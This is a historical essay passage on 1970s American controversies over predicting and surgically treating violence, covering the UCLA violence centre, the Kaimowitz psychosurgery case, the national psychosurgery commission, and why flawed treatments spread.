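In 1972 Louis Jolyon West, director of the Neuropsychiatric Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed a Center for the Study and Reduction of Violence there. Governor Ronald Reagan announced it in January 1973. According to Science for the People, whose writers opposed the plan, its first-year budget was $1.5 million. Half was to come from state health funds and half from the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration (LEAA), a US Justice Department agency that gave out money for fighting crime.

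West and his critics disagreed about what the early drafts had proposed. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1974) reports a debate that April between West and Lee Coleman, a psychiatrist in private practice. Coleman said that the centre had originally planned to use prisoners and involuntary mental patients as some of its subjects, and West did not dispute this. Coleman also said that the planners had recommended testing large numbers of boys for an extra Y chromosome and following those who had one, which he called surveillance. West replied that a link between XYY and violence was a plausible hypothesis. It was plausible in 1974, before the Danish results, but that was a weak reason to put children under observation.

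They disagreed most sharply over surgery. Coleman said there had been plans to experiment with brain implants. West said the centre had never intended "to plant electrodes in anybody's head", and that the paper in question only reviewed the literature for officials in Sacramento. West also denied that Frank Ervin, the co-author of *Violence and the Brain*, had ever been involved, though West had hoped he would be. Science for the People claimed that an early draft named Ervin as director of two projects and that later drafts assigned them to other people.

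Ervin had joined West's institute at about the time West first suggested the centre. The institute also had an earlier connection with Boston. Breggin quotes testimony from 1972 in which William Sweet asked Congress to fund West's institute as well as his own colleagues. These connections help explain why people expected the centre to continue the Boston work, but they do not show that West planned to operate on anyone.

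The most damaging document was a letter West wrote to the state's health director in January 1973 about a former missile base in the Santa Monica Mountains, which he described as securely fenced and fairly remote. He wanted to use the base for "experimental or model programs for the alteration of undesirable behavior", including impulsive aggression and drug abuse. He also suggested training police and parole officers there. The letter does not mention surgery, but it shows that West wanted to change behaviour as well as study it.

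Californians had other reasons to distrust official denials. According to Breggin, surgeons had operated on the brains of three California prisoners in 1968. In 1971 the state's prison department asked the University of California, San Francisco to operate on more inmates who had behaved violently. The university had made preliminary arrangements when the plan leaked to the press, and the department shelved it.

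Some staff at West's own institute opposed his centre, as did civil liberties and civil rights groups, prisoners' unions and the Black Panther Party. They objected that prisoners could not consent freely, and that research on individual brains would distract people from poverty and police violence. They also accused the centre of racism. Science for the People complained that the research on school violence was planned for mainly Black and Chicano neighbourhoods, and that biased courts had already shaped the prison population.

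Some went further and described the centre as a tool for suppressing dissent, but the surviving letters do not establish this. *The Surgical Elimination of Violence?* (Casey, 2015) notes that several government investigations rejected the same charge against psychosurgeons and the National Institute of Mental Health, though those investigations did not examine West's centre.

More moderate critics are harder to dismiss. When West asked the Southern California Psychiatric Society to endorse the centre, the society set up a task force instead. The task force approved of psychiatrists studying violence but concluded that this proposal lacked adequate safeguards. The first choice to head the centre's section on law and ethics was a veteran of the Los Angeles police. After critics objected, Richard Wasserstrom, a professor of law and philosophy at UCLA, agreed to take the role, but he soon resigned.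 In August 1973 he wrote to a state senator that the staff had not managed to present a "consistent, coherent and defensible conception" of the centre, and that he doubted its protections against improper experiments.

West's team revised the proposal several times. Later drafts ruled out surgery and said more about the social causes of violence. But the psychoanalyst Isidore Ziferstein, who taught at UCLA, complained that the projects had hardly changed. The staff suggested letting local people choose an advisory committee with real influence, but UCLA's chancellor vetoed this as a threat to academic freedom. By April 1974 West had renamed the centre the Project on Life-Threatening Behavior and promised that it would not study prisoners or anyone else held against their will.

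By then the centre had lost its funding. The state legislature had refused to pay for it, and in February 1974 the LEAA stopped supporting research that involved psychosurgery. Oelsner (1974) reported in *U.S. Bars Crime Fund Use On Behavioral Modification* that the decision went beyond surgery. Science for the People listed medical experiments and aversion therapy among the other things the agency would no longer fund.

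Senator Sam Ervin, who chaired a subcommittee on constitutional rights, had been questioning the LEAA about such research since the autumn of 1972. His staff's study, *Individual Rights and the Federal Role in Behavior Modification* (1974), found that several federal agencies were supporting behaviour modification without effective review or standards. The LEAA's decision applied only to its own funding and did not make any treatment illegal. West looked for other funding, but the centre never opened.

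### Why most of the people flagged are harmless

In November 1973 California's health and welfare secretary, Earl Brian, admitted that nobody yet knew how to predict violence in individuals. He still wanted West's centre to give officials realistic ways of detecting and preventing "bizarre violent acts". Better research might have produced a better test, but when violence is rare, even a good test can flag more harmless people than violent ones.

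Suppose that 1% of 100,000 people will commit serious violence, and that a test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 800 of the 1,000 dangerous people and 9,900 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only about 7% of the 10,700 people flagged are dangerous, because harmless people outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1. This problem affects any method of prediction, from a psychiatrist's interview to present-day software.

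People who defend prediction reply that nobody needs to test the whole population. If doctors or courts use the same test only on a high-risk group, such as men with several violent convictions, it does much better:

| Share who will be violent | Rightly flagged, per 100,000 | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of those flagged who are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 800 | 9,900 | 200 | 7% |
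| 10% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 | 47% |
| 30% | 24,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 77% |

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it does not help anyone who wants to screen schoolchildren or newborns, among whom future violence is rare. It also assumes a test far better than any that existed in the 1970s.

In *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, the psychologist John Monahan reviewed eight attempts to check predictions of violence. In these studies, between 54% and 99% of the people predicted to be dangerous were false positives. The worst result came from a study of more than 7,000 California parolees, in which officials classed one in five as potentially aggressive. Over the next year, 3.1 per 1,000 of that group committed a violent crime, compared with 2.8 per 1,000 of the others.

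A team led by Harry Kozol in Massachusetts did better with a high-risk group. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each offender. Of 49 men whom the team considered dangerous but who were released anyway, 17 (35%) committed a serious assault within five years. So did 31 of the 386 men (8%) whom the team considered safe. The team's judgments were clearly better than chance, but they were wrong about two thirds of the men it called dangerous, and it had called 31 of the 48 attackers safe. Its accuracy might have been higher if all the men it considered dangerous had been released, because the most dangerous ones probably stayed locked up.

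Some people counted as false positives may also have committed violence that the police never learned about. Monahan cites a survey of eight American cities in which victims had reported only 40% to 50% of violent crimes to the police. Unreported violence makes the predictors look less accurate than they were, but it does not show that the California label worked unless the police missed far more violence in one group than in the other.

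How many false positives are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Offering counselling to 10,700 people to reach 800 might be worth the money. Detaining them all would mean locking up 9,900 harmless people. Officials have reason to detain too many, because the press reports killings by released patients but not the detention of harmless ones. Mistaken detentions also go unnoticed, because nobody can see what the patient would have done outside.

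A court ruling in 1966 gave researchers a rare chance to check predictions of violence. The US Supreme Court held that New York had wrongly kept Johnnie Baxstrom in an institution for the criminally insane after his sentence ended, without a new hearing. The state then had to move nearly 1,000 similar patients, supposedly among its most dangerous, to ordinary mental hospitals. The hospitals prepared secure wards and taught their staff judo. Over the next four years, 20% of the patients assaulted someone, and only 3% had to go back to an institution for the criminally insane. Researchers also followed 121 patients who had left hospital. After an average of two and a half years, nine had been convicted of a crime, one of them for a violent act.

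## The Detroit experiment and the national inquiry into psychosurgery

In 1972 two doctors in Detroit planned to operate on the brains of men whom Michigan already held as dangerous. According to the Wayne County Circuit Court's *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb of the Lafayette Clinic wanted to compare two treatments for "uncontrollable aggression" in 24 patients. Some would lose part of the amygdala to surgery, and others would take cyproterone, which blocks testosterone. The state legislature voted $228,000 for the project, according to Gold's mid-1970s law review comment, *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*.

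All 24 subjects were to be "criminal sexual psychopaths", a legal category that let the state hold people for treatment without trying them for a crime. The doctors found only one suitable candidate for surgery, Louis Smith, whom the court called John Doe. Prosecutors had charged him with murdering and raping a student nurse at a mental hospital where he was a patient, and in January 1955, when he was 18, a court committed him to Ionia State Hospital. Michigan repealed the law in 1968 but continued to hold him. With nobody to compare him with, operating on Smith would have produced a case report rather than an experiment, but Rodin prepared to go ahead.

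In October 1972 Doe signed a consent form describing "outbursts of rage" that years of treatment had not controlled. According to the form, surgeons would put fine wires into his brain, record its activity and pass weak currents through the wires. The current might make him want to commit an aggressive or sexual act, but enough people would be there to control him. If the surgeons found a small abnormal area, they would destroy it; otherwise they would take the wires out.

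Slovenko wrote in *Psychosurgery* (1973) that Doe had no violent outbursts during his confinement. Gold agreed with Doe's lawyers that the case for surgery rested on a killing 18 years earlier, Doe's own reports of "undesirable emotional surges" and a somewhat abnormal recording from his scalp. Doe was already calm, so the operation could not have made him measurably calmer, but the surgeons could still have counted him as a success if he had stayed peaceful afterward.

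Rodin set up two committees to review the plan, and both approved it. One committee, made up of three doctors, reviewed the science. The other reviewed the consent, and its members were Ralph Slovenko, who was a professor of law and psychiatry, a Catholic monsignor, and an accountant. Doe's parents also signed the consent form, but later testified that they had agreed only to the electrodes.

Vernon Mark, the Boston surgeon whose book had promoted such operations, was a more surprising critic. In August 1972 Rodin told him about the plan to operate on patients without epilepsy. According to Rodin's memo, Mark became "extremely concerned" and told him they had no ethical right to do it. Rodin retorted that Mark's book had misled him by drawing conclusions about human aggression from people with epilepsy.

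### The ruling

Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal aid lawyer, heard about the operation in early January 1973, shortly before surgeons were due to insert the wires. He told the *Detroit Free Press* and then sued, without having met Doe. Because Doe had not asked for the lawsuit, the court gave him his own lawyers, two professors from the University of Michigan, according to Law Quad Notes. The publicity led the state's mental health director to cancel the project. The three judges continued the case anyway, since nothing prevented the state from reviving the project.

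On 23 March the judges ruled that Doe's detention was unconstitutional. A psychiatrist, Andrew Watson, testified that Doe posed a minimal risk, and the judges ordered his release.

In January, after the first newspaper stories, Doe told Slovenko that he would want the operation even if he were free, provided tests showed it would help. He denied that it was a way to get out, but called it "a step in obtaining my release". Luxenberg reports in *The Brain on Trial* (1973) that Doe told the court on 27 March, four days after the ruling on his detention, that he had changed his mind, but the article wrongly says that surgeons had already implanted the electrodes. According to the judges' opinion, Doe withdrew after his release.

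According to Slovenko, Doe said that nobody had pressed him to consent, but that he had wanted to look cooperative and improve his chances of release. Since the case began, he had read articles and a book about psychosurgery and now understood the risks better. The judges treated his change of mind as a sign of what confinement does to consent. But by then the state had cancelled the project and he had learned more about psychosurgery, so confinement may not fully explain the change. Either explanation undermines his original consent, since he had agreed partly to get out or without fully understanding the danger.

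In July the judges ruled that a patient held by the state against his will cannot validly consent to experimental psychosurgery. They wrote that valid consent must be competent, knowing and voluntary.

On competence, the judges accepted that a detained patient might be intelligent enough to understand the operation. But they reasoned that hospital staff make most of his decisions for him, and that years of this weaken his ability to make a serious one. Doe testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he preferred. Gold objected that the judges had no evidence that Doe was incapable of understanding the operation.

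The judges found that nobody could have the knowledge that informed consent requires, because the effects of the surgery were too uncertain. This argument was broader than they needed, since it applies equally to a volunteer living at home, and their ruling covered only detained patients like Doe.

Their reasoning on voluntariness was stronger. A man whom the state can hold indefinitely wants freedom above almost anything else, and his release may depend on pleasing the staff. The staff also controlled whether Doe could have a lamp in his room or picnic with his family on the grounds. Watson did not think anyone had deliberately coerced the patients at Ionia, but he said they would try almost anything to improve their situation.

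The judges tied all this to the weakness of the treatment, finding "no scientific basis" for believing that destroying part of the limbic system would control aggression in someone without a well-defined condition such as epilepsy. The operation could permanently dull Doe's emotions and impair his memory, and surgery on the amygdala sometimes made rage worse. Every witness agreed that psychosurgery could not guarantee that a dangerously violent person would be fit to return to the community.

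### The right to say yes

Lawyers for the two doctors argued that hardly any patient gives truly informed consent, because sick people tend to agree to whatever a competent doctor suggests. They wanted courts to examine consent case by case. The judges replied that if free patients struggle to give informed consent, detained ones must struggle more. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that detention makes valid consent impossible in every case.

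The ruling therefore denied detained people a choice that others had. A committed patient could not volunteer for the operation, even if his own behaviour tormented him and he understood the risks, and a parent or guardian could not consent for him. This would be a serious loss if the operation worked, but in 1973 it was unproven. A court could also correct a mistaken refusal later, but it could not restore brain tissue. The judges said that detained patients could already consent to accepted brain operations, and might be able to consent to this one if it stopped being experimental. Mark, who was stricter in one respect, thought surgeons should not operate even on prisoners with epilepsy, because truly informed consent was so hard to obtain.

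The judges added a constitutional argument that persuaded fewer people. They reasoned that free speech requires the freedom to generate ideas, which psychosurgery can damage, and that the right to privacy protects the mind. *The Devil's Advocate*, a column in a psychiatry and law journal, replied that the ordinary law of consent had already settled the case, and warned that the new principle could extend to medication, psychotherapy and even schools, all of which affect how people think.

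The California Court of Appeal soon considered a patient who wanted surgery. In *Aden v. Younger* (1976), a woman using the name Betty Roe challenged a state law that allowed psychosurgery only if three other doctors all approved. The judges accepted that blocking treatment can also restrict freedom of thought, because the patient's illness continues to impair it. But they considered such a review justified, even for competent volunteers, because the surgery was experimental and irreversible. They would let a committee decide whether detained patients could have the operation, instead of banning it for them. They struck down the law for other faults, including a rule that doctors must inform a relative, and the legislature passed a revised version.

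### Peter Breggin's campaign

The Detroit case came at the height of a campaign by Peter Breggin, the Washington psychiatrist who opposed the Boston operations. In early 1972 he had two long articles on the return of lobotomy entered in the *Congressional Record*, and he later testified in Detroit. He accused other leading psychosurgeons, as he had the Boston group, of treating politics as disease, and compared the practice to the Soviet diagnosis of dissidents.

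Many Black Americans had reason to take the charge seriously. In February 1973 the magazine *Ebony* published "New Threat to Blacks: Brain Surgery to Control Behavior". Orlando Andy, a surgeon at the University of Mississippi, was operating on hyperactive children, and critics saw the operations as a way to repress Black people. Breggin writes that *Ebony* quoted Andy saying people involved in uprisings could have "abnormal pathologic brains" and should undergo tests.

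Some of Breggin's best evidence came from an unpublished speech by Rodin, which became an exhibit at the Detroit trial. In it, Rodin discussed the city's riots and argued that children of limited intelligence tend to become violent when people treat them as equals. He suggested that castrating "dumb young males" who riot could prevent much violence. He worried that brain surgery alone would leave a "more placid dullard" free to father more dull and aggressive children. Harry Sharp had made a similar argument to prison officials in 1907. The research proposal covered only committed patients, but Rodin, who was in charge of the research, had thought about a much larger group.

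Frank Ervin, Mark's co-author, answered that psychosurgery would be a poor tool for controlling a population. It takes skilled staff and elaborate equipment and is hard to hide, whereas a government could give drugs secretly and on a large scale. The psychiatrist Willard Gaylin likewise told a Senate subcommittee that a would-be dictator would find television, schools and drugs far more convenient. They were right that psychosurgery would be a poor way to control 200 million people, but their argument is less reassuring for a few dozen men in a state hospital, where the staff, equipment and patients are already in one place.

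### The National Commission's inquiry

In September 1973 Senator Beall proposed a two-year halt to psychosurgery in hospitals that received federal money. The Senate dropped the idea because it knew too little about the subject. Congress instead told a new body, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, to find out who was having these operations and what happened to the patients. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published the commission's findings in May 1977.

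Nobody had an exact count of psychosurgical operations. The psychiatrist John Donnelly had sent questionnaires to 1,901 neurosurgeons, and about three quarters replied. They reported an average of 324 operations a year from 1971 to 1973. Allowing for those who had not replied, the commission estimated a total of about 414 a year, but Donnelly told the commission that the figure was about 500. Four surgeons had performed 48% of the operations reported for 1973. Surgeons who did no more than three a year accounted for about a quarter of operations, and the psychologist Elliot Valenstein doubted that they could keep up their skills.

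Valenstein also asked some of the busiest surgeons about their patients' race. Of 600 patients, one was Black, two were Asian American and six were Hispanic. About one in nine Americans was Black at the time, so a proportionate number of Black patients would have been around 65. The surgeons had an interest in the answer, and Valenstein did not have figures from all of them. The figures are still strong evidence against the claim that surgeons were already operating on Black Americans in large numbers, though they don't show what Rodin or Andy would have done with more money and fewer critics. Unlike Breggin, Jesse Barber, a Black neurosurgeon at Howard University, concluded that opposition to psychosurgery was keeping minority patients from an operation that might help them.

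The commission paid two independent teams to examine patients. Allan Mirsky and Maressa Orzack of Boston University saw 27 people who had undergone various operations, mostly on the frontal lobes or the cingulate, a strip of tissue involved in emotion and pain. Fourteen had very favourable outcomes and would have the surgery again, and seven more improved moderately. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hans-Lukas Teuber and colleagues examined 34 patients of a single surgeon who made small lesions in the cingulate. Nine of the 11 patients with persistent pain had complete or nearly complete relief, and five of the seven with depression had full or partial relief. Results were mixed among the other 16, who had obsessions or other psychiatric disorders.

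Neither team found much damage. Mirsky's patients were worse than similar patients without surgery at switching from one sorting rule to another, and Teuber's had trouble learning a maze by touch. Three of the 61 patients had their first seizures after surgery. This record was far better than lobotomy's. But Mirsky's comparison group of eight took only the tests of thinking and behaviour, so it could not show how many of the patients would have recovered without surgery. Teuber's team also suspected that the surgeon's devotion to his patients might explain part of his success.

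The most important limit of this evidence for the question of violence is that the patients mainly had depression, obsessions or pain. Patients with those conditions are suffering themselves and can say whether the suffering has stopped. Surgeons operate for violence largely to protect other people, usually on a different part of the brain, and often on someone who cannot report what he has lost. Pain relief after a cingulate lesion is almost no evidence of whether destroying the amygdala stops assaults. The commission acknowledged that its evidence concerned different operations from the one in Detroit, and that researchers still disagreed about whether surgery helped aggressive people without clear brain damage.

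The lawyer George Annas argued in *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery* (1977) that the evidence was weak even for the conditions the teams had studied. The commission had stretched Congress's definition of psychosurgery to include operations for the emotional response to pain, and 11 of the 15 pain patients were successes. Annas calculated that excluding the pain patients lowered the overall success rate from just over half to about 43%. Twenty of the remaining 46 patients had needed more than one operation. Counting each failed first operation as a failure lowered the rate to below 30%, less than an earlier estimate for placebo surgery. That method understates how many patients eventually recovered, but it is a reasonable way to judge a single operation. Annas also pointed out that the four surgeons had volunteered their cases, and surgeons rarely volunteer their worst cases.

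### Recommendations and the government's answer

The commission decided against a ban. It recommended that surgeons operate only to treat an individual's psychiatric disorder, never for social control. A hospital review board would first have to check the surgeon's skill, the choice of patient, the plans for follow-up and the patient's consent. For voluntary patients in mental institutions, a national board would also have to find that the operation had a demonstrable benefit for their condition.

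A court would also have to approve operations on prisoners, committed patients and adults who could not consent, and no surgeon could operate on them if they objected. Operations on children would need a court's approval too. The commission thus rejected the Detroit judges' absolute rule. It agreed that institutions weaken people's ability to choose freely, but thought it unfair to assume that no detained person could make this choice. It also wanted the government to record every operation and its outcome.

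Patricia King, a law professor on the commission, supported most of this but dissented because she wanted a court to review the cases of voluntary patients in institutions too. The commission had assumed, without data, that these patients were freer than committed ones, and King suggested that some might have "volunteered" for hospital as part of a plea bargain. She called it "outrageous" to leave a hospital board to decide whether such patients could consent. She also abstained on a recommendation that the government support more research, because people might read it as an endorsement.

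Annas had a different worry about further research. He argued that psychosurgery would be more dangerous to society if it worked, because officials would be tempted to use it on prisoners and dissidents. Before anyone proved that surgeons could safely operate to control violence, he wanted the country to decide whether they ever should. His argument is a good reason to set the rules early, but a weaker reason to avoid finding out whether psychosurgery works, since lobotomy had spread widely without good evidence that it did.

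In November 1978, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare declined to seek a new law on psychosurgery. Its *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978) argued that psychosurgery was rare, often helped, seldom did harm and was not a tool of social control. The claim about harm relied heavily on evidence from 61 volunteers. Professional associations would instead form a joint committee, write guidelines and encourage hospitals to set up review panels, and surgeons would comply voluntarily.

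The department was stricter than the commission about federally supported operations. It planned to ban them for prisoners, children, committed patients and anyone unable to consent, at least until there was better evidence of safety and benefit. The ban would have stopped almost no operations, because nearly all psychosurgery took place in private practice, which it did not cover. The Public Health Service performed and supported no psychosurgery, and Medicare and Medicaid paid for few operations, if any.

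## How experts came to agree, and what ended the agreement

In the late 1970s Americans still disagreed about psychosurgery. The neurosurgeons' associations accepted it for some patients, the federal government had decided against a new law, and Congressman Louis Stokes wanted to ban it in every health facility with federal support. The other practices also had informed opponents while they were in use, so we should check how many experts agreed before asking why. The seven cases compare as follows.

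| Practice | Theory | What counted as success | Who chose the patients | Reversible? | What ended or limited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sterilising prisoners | Crime is hereditary | Nothing anyone could check for a generation | Prison doctor and managers | Rarely | Courts, then repeal |
| Castration and hormone drugs | Sexual drive causes sexual crime | No new sexual convictions | Doctors, courts and some of the men | Drugs mostly, surgery no | Most of Europe dropped the surgery; the drugs continue |
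| Frontal lobotomy | Fixed ideas or excessive emotion | Discharge and quieter behaviour | Hospital doctors, with relatives | No | A substitute drug |
| Calming drugs | Psychosis or arousal causes violence | Ratings by staff and carers | Doctors, often at carers' request | Mostly | Courts and campaigns limit them |
| Surgery on the amygdala or hypothalamus | Overactive rage circuit | Ratings by surgeons and carers | Surgeons, other doctors and parents | Lesions no, stimulation mostly | Rare, but continues |
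| Screening for future violence | A test can find violent people early | Nobody settled this | Researchers | A label is hard to remove | Protest and loss of funds |
| The Detroit experiment | Overactive rage circuit | It never began | Researchers, among detained men | Surgery no | Publicity and a lawsuit |

### How wide the agreement was

Few doctors performed the operations. The national commission on psychosurgery, whose findings the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published, had survey answers from 1,428 American neurosurgeons. Of these, 75 (5%) had performed psychosurgery in 1971 and 59 (4%) in 1973. The surgeons who did were the most convinced of its value. One of them, M. Hunter Brown of California, told the commission that in skilled hands the newer operations had the best ratio of benefit to risk in neurological surgery. The neurosurgeons' associations also said that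 the benefits far outweighed the risks and that the operations were no longer experimental.

Researchers who studied the brain without operating on patients were less sure. Richard Thompson and John Flynn, who spoke for the American Psychological Association's specialists in animal behaviour and the brain, found no compelling case for psychosurgery in either animal or human research. The members of the International Neuropsychological Society split almost evenly over whether surgery to dull emotion could be acceptable for some psychiatric patients. Even neurosurgeons who supported operating for depression did not always support it for violence. Ernest Bates of San Francisco thought psychosurgery often relieved certain mental disorders, but he questioned its use for violence because nobody had found a place in the brain that caused aggression.

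Hospital administrators had more to gain from a quiet ward than most researchers did, yet they disagreed too. The superintendent of one state hospital said of his lobotomy patients that "even when they improved they are nothing to brag about". The director of a major psychiatric institute wanted to stop the operation altogether, according to Astral Codex Ten's review of Elliot Valenstein's history of lobotomy.

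Legislators often kept a law after scientists had stopped supporting it. Indiana kept its sterilisation law for 38 years after the American Medical Association's report found very little scientific basis for it. A law can stay in force even if legislators no longer believe in it.

The wider medical profession mostly allowed these treatments without endorsing them. In 1941 an editorial in the American Medical Association's journal called "violent unreasoning opposition" to lobotomy inexcusable, but it also said that no doctor could yet tell whether the operation was worthwhile. This was a fair summary of the evidence, but it left every hospital free to operate while waiting for better studies, and most American lobotomies came later. Much of the criticism concerned technique, and neurosurgeons who were appalled by Freeman's ice pick generally kept performing lobotomies themselves.

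A treatment can spread without wide agreement if the person who wants it can keep asking doctors until one agrees. Before Freeman lobotomised Howard Dully at age 12, the boy's stepmother had consulted six psychiatrists, who all told her he was normal. If only one doctor in ten would approve an operation, a relative who asks seven has a slightly better than even chance of finding one who will. Patients needed the other doctors to stop the few who were willing, but most did not object strongly enough to do so.

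So the agreement was strong among practitioners and much weaker outside their circle. We need to explain why the practitioners were so confident and why so many others let them continue.

### Testing the proposed causes

Valenstein blamed the spread of lobotomy on six things: desperate patients and families, ambitious doctors, uncritical colleagues, an uncritical press, rivalry between medical specialities, and the cost of running state hospitals. Most of these explanations sound right for lobotomy, but the other cases are a better test because Valenstein did not have those cases in mind.

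The cost of hospital care explains much of why these treatments spread. In 1941 the superintendent of Delaware State Hospital told a medical meeting that about 180 of his 1,250 patients were suitable for lobotomy, at $250 each. He expected 18 of them to die and 81 to leave hospital, and calculated that the hospital would save $351,000 over ten years by no longer caring for these 99 people. About $64,000 of that saving would have come from the deaths. Similar pressure to quiet patients or free beds helped spread antipsychotics in care homes and sterilisation at Fort Wayne. This pressure does not explain the castration of men who were living at home and asked for it, or the testing of newborn boys in Boston. Crowded institutions seem to explain why a treatment spread quickly once doctors had it better than they explain why doctors believed in it.

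In most of the cases, the people who gave the treatment also judged the results. Valenstein reviewed the psychosurgery literature of the early and mid-1970s for the national commission and found 152 articles that reported results in patients. More than half reported no objective test results, and 16 of the 70 that did gave only an IQ score. He also rated the articles' scientific design from 1 (best) to 6 (description alone, with no comparison group). Almost 90% of the American articles scored 4 or worse, and 41% scored 6.

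Only 26 of the 152 articles concerned American operations, so 41% is about 11 articles. The ratings are also not direct evidence about the lobotomy era. But they make the later surgeons harder to excuse, because researchers had already published controlled studies of lobotomy by then. At most 27% of the neurosurgeons who performed psychosurgery published their results, and those with poor results had little reason to publish.

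Studies with the same weakness can also agree. *Frontal Leukotomy and Related Psychosurgical Procedures in the Era Before Antipsychotics (1935-1954)* (Swayze, 1995) found that many early uncontrolled studies reported considerable benefit in at least a third of patients. A doctor who read several of them could easily take this for replication. But if each hospital operated on patients when they were at their worst and let the surgical team rate their progress, the studies would have agreed even if the operation did nothing. In Moniz's first series, four of the seven "recovered" patients had their last recorded observation less than 11 days after surgery.

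Castration is a partial exception, because researchers counted new convictions instead of asking the surgeon for an opinion. Their comparison groups were often poor, but a doctor's hope that the operation had worked could not change the count. This may help explain why castration has some of the better evidence of an effect.

Many of the patients could not refuse, including Indiana's prisoners, the children in Madras and the men at Vacaville. But that cannot be the whole explanation, since many people wanted these treatments. Raz (2014) argues in *Looking Back* that lobotomy was once popular with patients as well as doctors. One of Freeman's patients, who had paralysing anxiety, wrote to him, "When are you going to perform the third transorbital lobotomy and cure me?" The patient promised to buy a calendar and mark off the days. Such a letter shows demand, but it is poor evidence of benefit,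 since the writer was still ill after two operations. When patients cannot refuse, doctors also never find out how many would have declined or stopped. Doctors at Boston State Hospital found out only when a judge gave patients a right to refuse drugs.

Prestige did more to protect lobotomy than to start it. Thousands of Americans had already had the operation when Moniz won the Nobel Prize in 1949, although Valenstein dates its peak to the next three years. Moniz and Freeman were already senior when they began, and well-placed colleagues gave them the benefit of the doubt. Mark, Ervin and Sweet had the same advantage at Harvard's hospitals. But sterilisation spread even though Harry Sharp, an advocate of sterilisation, was an obscure prison doctor.

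Doctors also used animal results selectively. John Fulton and Carlyle Jacobsen had operated on two chimpanzees, and only one became calmer. The other had been performing well, but after surgery she made many mistakes and began to throw tantrums. Together, the two results gave no reason to expect calm. Moniz and even Fulton often claimed that both animals had become more placid, and the Nobel committee repeated the error in its citation. In the 1970s Valenstein and Stephan Chorover made the same complaint about surgery for rage, citing reports that damage to the limbic system had unpredictable effects on animals and often made them more aggressive. This cause fits the brain operations well but hardly applies to sterilisation, whose supporters relied on family trees, or to antipsychotics, whose calming effect doctors first noticed in people.

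The press did much to promote lobotomy. According to *American Lobotomy* (2014), a history of how people portrayed the operation, it was introduced as a "miracle cure" that would empty the asylums. One newspaper ran a headline calling it no worse than having a tooth out. For *Portrayal of Lobotomy in the Popular Press* (1999), Gretchen Diefenbach and colleagues systematically analysed American newspaper and magazine articles from 1935 to 1960. They found that the early articles were uncritical and sensational, although doctors' disagreements at the time gave reporters material for a more balanced story. The coverage became more negative over the years.

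Diefenbach and colleagues concluded that biased reporting may have helped lobotomy spread so fast. Their caution is justified, because an analysis of articles cannot show what persuaded a hospital to operate. Reporters could also have been following the doctors, first in their enthusiasm and then in their doubts. In the other cases, the press spread the false story about Richard Speck's chromosomes, but it also exposed the plans to operate on prisoners in California and on Louis Smith in Detroit.

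The most common of these causes across the cases is that the treating doctors judged their own results. This also makes the other causes more dangerous, because ambition or a crowded ward does less harm when someone independent checks the patients.

### Information cascades

Doctors can also agree on a bad treatment without being ambitious, biased or short of hospital beds. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an information cascade, people sensibly copy those who chose before them and ignore their own information.

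Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt an operation that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each doctor has her own evidence, perhaps from a few patients, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. She can also see what every earlier doctor chose, but not the evidence behind the choice.

The first doctor follows her own evidence, so the second can infer what it was. He makes the same choice if his evidence agrees with hers. If it conflicts, the two cancel out, and we can assume he follows his own. If both operate, the third doctor knows that both had favourable evidence. She then operates even if her own is unfavourable, because it is outnumbered two to one. The fourth doctor therefore can't learn anything about her evidence from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him, so a thousand doctors may operate on the evidence of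 two.

The first two doctors are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next two doctors start again. The chance that the profession eventually settles on the wrong treatment is:

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.16

Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that a doctor with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin. That raises the error rate to about 25%, because later doctors can no longer be sure what the second doctor's evidence was.

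An error rate of 16% is better than the 30% of a doctor who ignores everybody else. But five doctors who shared their evidence and took a majority vote would also be wrong about 16% of the time, so the profession gains almost nothing from the evidence of its members beyond the first five. If 25 doctors shared their evidence and voted the same way, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues apply the idea to medical fads, with tonsillectomy as their main example. Surgeons routinely removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938 some parts of England had half the national rate and others had three times that rate. Only local medical opinion seemed to explain the difference, as would be expected if each area had its own cascade. The economists suggest that patients seeking a second opinion consider not telling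 the second doctor what the first one said.

The early spread of lobotomy looks somewhat like a cascade. Freeman and Watts operated within a year of Moniz's first case, and Valenstein thought that influential doctors who praised Moniz's evidence were often repeating one another without having read his book. The later history fits less well. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that cascades are fragile, because the people in them are close to indifferent and can be swayed by a little new information. In one example from the 1992 paper, 81% of groups end up making the right choice when no public evidence arrives, and 98% do when about ten pieces arrive over the course of 1,000 decisions. Lobotomy, however, continued for years after doctors had published reports of damage to patients' personalities, and sterilisation outlasted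 its scientific justification by decades. Something stronger than imitation must have sustained both practices, most likely their usefulness to the institutions.

The model also leaves out things that mattered in these cases. Everyone in it gains equally from the right choice, whereas a hospital could gain from an operation that harmed the patient. In the basic version, doctors see only one another's choices, but real doctors talked, wrote papers and gave lectures. Later versions allow for conversation, social networks and imperfect reasoning. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) discusses how people who are overconfident in their own evidence can help everyone else, because they reveal what they know by acting on it. But modest overconfidence is not enough to prevent cascades towards the wrong choice.

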